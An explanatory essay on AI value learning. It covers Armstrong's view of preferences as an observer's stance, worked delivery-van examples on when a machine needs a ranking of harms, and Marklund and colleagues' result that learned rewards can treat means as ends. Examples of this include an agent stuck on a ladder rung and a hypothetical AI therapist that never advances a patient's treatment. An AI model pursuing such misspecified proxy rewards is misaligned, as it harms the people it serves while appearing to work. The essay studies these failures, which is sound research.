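In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Stuart Armstrong (2019) argues that an agent's preferences are an interpretation that an observer adopts for some purpose, and that the agent's having them "is not a fact about the world". This goes further than his theorem with Mindermann, which showed that behaviour alone fits any reward function.

The idea builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which we treat something as a rational agent to predict it. This works well for a program that plays Go. But Armstrong says that we look for people's preferences so that we can satisfy them, and that the interpretation that best predicts people needn't be the best one for that purpose. Evolution gave us the machinery for empathy, so we naturally see other people as trying to do good things and sometimes failing. An AI without this machinery could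 predict people perfectly and still conclude that they are fully rational, and Armstrong says the AI would not be wrong.

A reader called Veedrac accepted that simplicity can't distinguish a planner and a reward from the reverse of both, but thought it might distinguish real people. A physical person who competently pursues good outcomes could be simpler than one who pursues bad outcomes and always fails. Armstrong replied that the first kind of person only seems simpler to us because we already have the machinery for understanding her. In the same way, "Thor is angry" seems a simpler explanation of a storm than electromagnetism, though it is far more complicated.

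However, we can judge an interpretation by how well it explains behaviour and fits evidence from the brain, as well as by how simple it seems and how well it predicts. The philosopher Don Ross, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats preferences as real when they capture patterns in behaviour that we couldn't explain as well without them. Suppose Nadia slows down near schools, feels sick when she hears about an accident, and says that people matter more than parcels. One judgement, that hurting someone is worse, explains all three. An observer who thinks she would rather hurt people must suppose that she fails to act on this wish, misreports it and has the wrong feelings about it. He can build all of that into her planner and predict her just as well, but only by assuming that a mechanism in her brain reverses her wishes every time. If neuroscientists looked for that mechanism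 and found only a judgement that hurting people is worse, they would have evidence against his interpretation that her behaviour couldn't provide.

Nadia may have no ranking of the dog and the photographs. If her answers change with the question and her brain contains no settled comparison, saying that she considers one outcome worse doesn't explain anything she does. An observer who still needs a ranking, perhaps because he has to act for her, will have to choose one himself or ask her to decide.

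## When does a system that learns human values need the ranking?

A machine that drives the van for Nadia may never need to know whether she would rather lose the photographs or kill the dog. If it can always deliver the parcel safely, any ranking of the accidents will do. In September 2009, two commenters on the LessWrong post *The utility curve of the human population* disagreed about whether designers could count on a safe option always being available.

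One of them, who wrote as cousin_it, doubted that there was a single correct way to turn a person's preferences into a utility function. Those preferences have gaps and can be circular, so any complete ranking must depart from them somewhere. But cousin_it also thought this might not matter. Writing down someone's preferences over all possible futures is a different task from designing an algorithm that leads to one good future, and such an algorithm "may never actually have to worry about torture vs dust specks". *The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”* discusses this well-known dilemma, which asks whether 50 years of torture for one person is worse than a speck of dust in the eye for each of a googolplex people, far more than the number of atoms in the visible universe.

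Vladimir Nesov replied that an algorithm is a strategy, and what it does depends on what it observes: "When you design an algorithm, you design behaviors for all possible futures." A program that drives a van will do something when its only options are to hit a wall or a child, even if its designers never considered that case.

As Nesov says, the designers have to specify some behaviour for that situation, but that doesn't mean they have to specify the right one. If the van never ends up there, it doesn't matter which behaviour they chose. So the designers need to know how often the machine will face such a situation, and how much harm a wrong choice would do.

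### When a safe delivery stops being possible

As long as the machine can be certain of delivering the parcel safely (A), cousin_it's argument works. The machine only has to rank A first and recognise when A is available, so a mistake about how smashing the parcel (B) ranks against hurting a pedestrian (C) doesn't change what it does.

Suppose the van is already on the ice and can only hit the wall or a pedestrian. A machine that has learned only from successful deliveries can't distinguish the true utilities from the swapped ones, so it gives them equal weight.

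| | If the true utilities are right | If the swapped utilities are right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits the wall (B) | −100 | −10,000 | −5,050 |
| Hits the pedestrian (C) | −10,000 | −100 | −5,050 |

The averages are equal, so the machine might as well toss a coin. With the right utilities, it would lose only 100. Learning which utilities are right is therefore worth 4,950 minutes of delay in that emergency, or about three and a half days. If the emergency arises once in 10,000 trips, that is about half a minute per trip, and a ten-minute conversation with the driver would make up for the time it took after about 20 trips.

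Few designers would start from equal weights, because they know that most people mind hurting someone more than breaking a parcel. If the machine gives the swapped utilities a probability p below one half, it hits the wall, and the answer is worth 9,900 × p minutes. If p is 1%, that is 99 minutes in the emergency, or 0.6 seconds per trip.

The ranking is also worth little if the two outcomes are about equally bad. If a machine had their utilities, −100 and −110, but no information about which was which, it would lose only 5 minutes on average by guessing. The ranking is worth a lot when one outcome is far worse than the other and the machine can't determine which. General knowledge about people settles many of these cases, but not those that depend on something particular to one person. For example, a machine may be unable to distinguish a box containing the only photographs of somebody's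 mother from any other parcel.

### When every trip carries some risk

On real roads a safe delivery is never quite certain, so the machine constantly has to trade one risk against another. Suppose two routes to the customer are equally quick. A cobbled lane has a 1 in 100 chance of breaking the parcel, and a smooth road past a school has a 1 in 5,000 chance of hurting someone. To the original driver, the risk on the cobbled lane is as bad as 0.01 × 100 = 1 minute of delay, and the risk by the school is as bad as 0.0002 × 10,000 = 2 minutes. She takes the cobbled lane, as would anyone who thought C was more than 50 times as bad as B.

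A machine could know that C is worse and still choose the wrong road. The observer who fitted a softmax model to accident rates concluded that hurting a pedestrian was less than three times as bad as smashing a parcel. A machine using that estimate would drive past the school every time. Over 25,000 trips a year, it would hurt about five people to save about 250 parcels.

People face the same trade-offs, so the machine can learn the ratio from the roads and precautions they choose. It can also learn from emergencies on the ice, but it would need to observe some before facing one itself.

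### When the machine can do what nobody could do before

Human behaviour becomes a poor guide when a machine has options that people have never had. For example, a system that schedules deliveries for a whole country could prevent one serious injury a year by making ten million customers wait one second longer, or about 167,000 minutes in total. If each customer's time counts as much as the driver's, and if tiny delays to different people add up, the wait is as bad as nearly 17 injuries by her utilities. But nothing she has done shows whether such delays add up, which is exactly what people disagree about in the dust specks case.

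Greater ability can both reduce and increase the need for a ranking. A machine that sees the child earlier than any human driver could will slow down earlier and less often have to choose between the child and the wall. But if it is put in charge of more vans, roads or people, it will face more choices like the one about the ten million customers. The machine can reach cousin_it's one good future only if it can find a route that avoids these choices, or if its answers to them don't matter much.

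### Mistaking a means for an end

A machine can also fail when a safe delivery is available, if it mistakes something the driver does on the way for something she wants in itself. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how small this mistake can be. Their example has three states, which we can picture as waiting at the depot, standing at the customer's door with a parcel, and having just delivered it. A minute at the depot has a reward of 0, a minute at the door −1, and a delivery a large reward M. After each delivery the van returns to the depot, where it has a small chance ε of leaving with a new parcel each minute.

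Let M be 100 and ε be 1 in 100. If the machine hands over every parcel at once, each round takes 102 minutes on average and earns 99. Suppose it has learned every reward correctly, except that it assigns +1 instead of −1 to each minute at the door.

| What the machine does | Average per minute by the learned rewards | Average per minute by the true rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Delivers every parcel | 0.99 | 0.97 |
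| Stands at the door for ever | 1 | −1 |

An error of 2 on a scale from −1 to 100 is enough to make the machine follow the worst policy available. The driver would never stand at the door all day, so a record of her deliveries gives the machine little direct evidence of how bad that avoided outcome would be.

Marklund and colleagues trace the mistake to the way people choose. Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream, may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the first case, a helpful assistant would cook vegetables more often, and in the second it would look for healthier ice cream. The standard method of learning rewards from comparisons leaves out what people expect to happen after they choose.

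Suppose people do count it, and they compare single steps from the same state, with comparisons that link all the states. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the method then learns the value of each state, including everything the state leads to, and treats that value as the reward for being there. Standing at the door has a high value because a delivery comes next. With ε at 1 in 100, a machine that maximised these learned rewards would stay at the door whenever a delivery was worth more than about 1.01. If people compare longer stretches of behaviour, the method learns a mixture of reward and value. Even a small amount of value in the mixture leads to the worst policy if M is large enough and ε small enough.

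A machine that receives a state's value as its reward collects that value again for every minute it stays in the state. Potential shaping doesn't cause this problem, because its bonuses cancel out over a whole history.

Something similar happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. Ibarz and colleagues (2018) trained an agent on learned rewards, and it stayed on the ladder's top rung indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute or so, then for longer and longer. An AI that had learned to value the short periods for their own sake might never move on to longer ones, especially since a cured patient would stop coming. The company would presumably notice and correct this, but the AI might then get stuck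 on another intermediate step.

The therapist is hypothetical, and the proof about slight mixtures covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem elsewhere when the agent can't reach the most rewarding states often but can easily repeat a step that leads towards them and is itself worse than average. If a delivery van couldn't wait at the door, for instance because the customer took the parcel straight away, the same error in the learned reward would do no harm.

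### Asking before acting

If it is unclear which utility function is right, a machine could keep several and ask a person before doing anything that depends on the difference. MIT Technology Review's *Giving algorithms a sense of uncertainty could make them more ethical* describes two ways to program this uncertainty, using the example of a machine whose actions affect soldiers and civilians. With a partial ordering, the designers rank friendly soldiers and friendly civilians above enemy soldiers but specify no preference between the two friendly groups. With an uncertain ordering, they give the machine several complete rankings, each with a probability.

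The machine can tell from a partial ordering that it has a question, but not whether the answer is worth a person's time. Lists with probabilities also show how likely a guess is to be wrong. To calculate the 4,950 minutes, the machine needed utilities too, because a list doesn't show how much worse one item is than the next. It also needed to keep both utility functions. If it had kept only the swapped one, it would have calculated that asking was worth nothing and would have hit the pedestrian.

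Nobody can answer a question in the half-second before a crash, so the machine has to foresee the choice and ask in advance. With 1,000 kinds of accident, there are 499,500 pairs to compare. If the answers were perfectly consistent, about 8,500 well-chosen questions could rank all the accidents, but that is still a lot for one person to answer. It would make sense to start with the pairs for which the chance of needing the answer, multiplied by the harm from guessing wrong, is greatest.

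Interpreting the answers is harder. Nesov argued that the strategies we would need to compare are too large for a person to comprehend, and that turning them into yes-or-no questions in English loses much of what matters. People also make errors, and Nesov wanted the correct answer, not whatever someone happened to say. cousin_it replied that this requires some way to tell the signal from the noise, which Nesov didn't offer, and asked whether Nesov also believed in an ideal market price that real trading taints.

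We don't need a ranking for the wall and the child, because almost anyone would give the same answer however we asked. But the same person might answer differently about the ten million customers depending on whether we described a one-second wait or 167,000 lost minutes. So asking people works worst in the cases where the machine has the least other evidence.

### The price of caution

Another response is to choose the action whose worst result, across the whole feasible set, is least bad. But a perfect driver's record puts no lower limit on the utility of B or C, so even the smallest chance of either makes the worst case infinitely bad. A machine following this rule would never leave the depot.

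The designers could set a limit of −10,000 on both. The machine would then guard against broken parcels as though each were as bad as an injury. It would accept up to 500 minutes of delay to cut the chance of a broken parcel by 0.05, whereas the original driver would accept only 5. On the ice, caution wouldn't help it choose between the wall and the pedestrian, since either could turn out to be worth −10,000. Tossing a coin would guarantee an average of −5,050 whichever utilities were right, but a manufacturer would find that hard to defend in court.

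Caution has a much smaller downside if the machine exercises it early. Slowing down near the school adds a couple of minutes and is reasonable under both the true and the swapped utilities, because it makes the machine less likely to ever have to choose between B and C.

### Keeping away from unfamiliar situations

Armstrong (2019), in *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations*, extends this kind of caution to situations in which our values stop making clear sense. We object to slavery partly because slaves are unwilling, but we can imagine a race of beings designed to enjoy serving. Once they exist, there may be no point in freeing them against their will. Armstrong would still rather we never created such beings and used robots that aren't conscious instead. He proposes an automatic penalty for situations like this, where the ideas we associate with a strong preference no longer occur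 together, though our other preferences can outweigh it.

One reader replied that a machine which maximises its estimate of human preferences has a reason to do this anyway. If it compares 1,000 possible futures that are all worth 0, and its estimates are typically off by 1, the highest estimate will be about 3.2, and the machine will bring about the future it has overrated most. If it underrates a future, it only misses an opportunity, so it should guess low when in doubt. The reader added that a machine with a whole probability distribution over the estimates wouldn't need a separate rule. Armstrong agreed four years later. However, the probabilities would have to be sensible to begin with, and they may not be in a situation unlike anything the machine has learned from.

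Underestimating the value of avoided outcomes works well while something better is available. A machine that underrates both B and C still delivers the parcel, whereas one that overrates either might pursue that outcome instead. But underrating both doesn't help the machine choose between them on the ice.

Another reader worried that the rule favours the values we have now. People in a world where nobody had conceived of liberty might be as reluctant to move to our world as we would be to move to theirs. Armstrong accepted that the proposal gives present preferences a special place, because it aims to work out what actual people want, but said it still allows a machine to trade some of those preferences against others.

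Sometimes the system also has no familiar option to choose. For the system that schedules ten million deliveries, either keeping or changing the timetable implies a judgment about how much one-second delays matter. The penalty can steer a machine away from creating willing slaves, but it can't help the machine avoid a question that every option raises.

### Settling for good enough

Armstrong has also argued that a machine doesn't have to weigh our values exactly right. Suppose it maximises qP + (1 − q)H, where P measures how far a person gets what she prefers, H measures how much pleasure she feels, and q is a weight between 0 and 1. Changing q from 5% to 95% would lead to very different futures, but Armstrong thinks all of them would be acceptable because the machine would still pursue both goals. The danger is that the machine might make her happy while ignoring her preferences if q is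 close to 0, or give her everything she chose and leave her miserable if q is close to 1.

This works when some option does reasonably well by every standard, as a safe delivery does, but no option on the ice does. The machine hits the wall if it gives the true utilities a weight above 50%, and the pedestrian if the weight is below 50%. Weights from 5% to 95% can therefore lead to either outcome, and only one of them is acceptable to the driver.

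An acceptable future may still be far worse than an ideal one. *No easy eutopia*, an essay on how good the future could be, compares futures using gambles. An ideal future is more than twice as good as another future if a 50–50 gamble between the ideal one and near-term extinction is better than getting that other future for certain. By this measure, a certain future with 40% of the ideal one's value is worse than a coin toss between the ideal future and extinction. Most people would refuse the coin toss, which suggests that they consider a merely good future worth more than half as much as an ideal one. If they are right, settling for good enough is a sound policy. To find out whether they are, a machine would have to compare the gap between two good futures with the drop to a terrible one, and people's everyday choices offer little evidence about the size of either.
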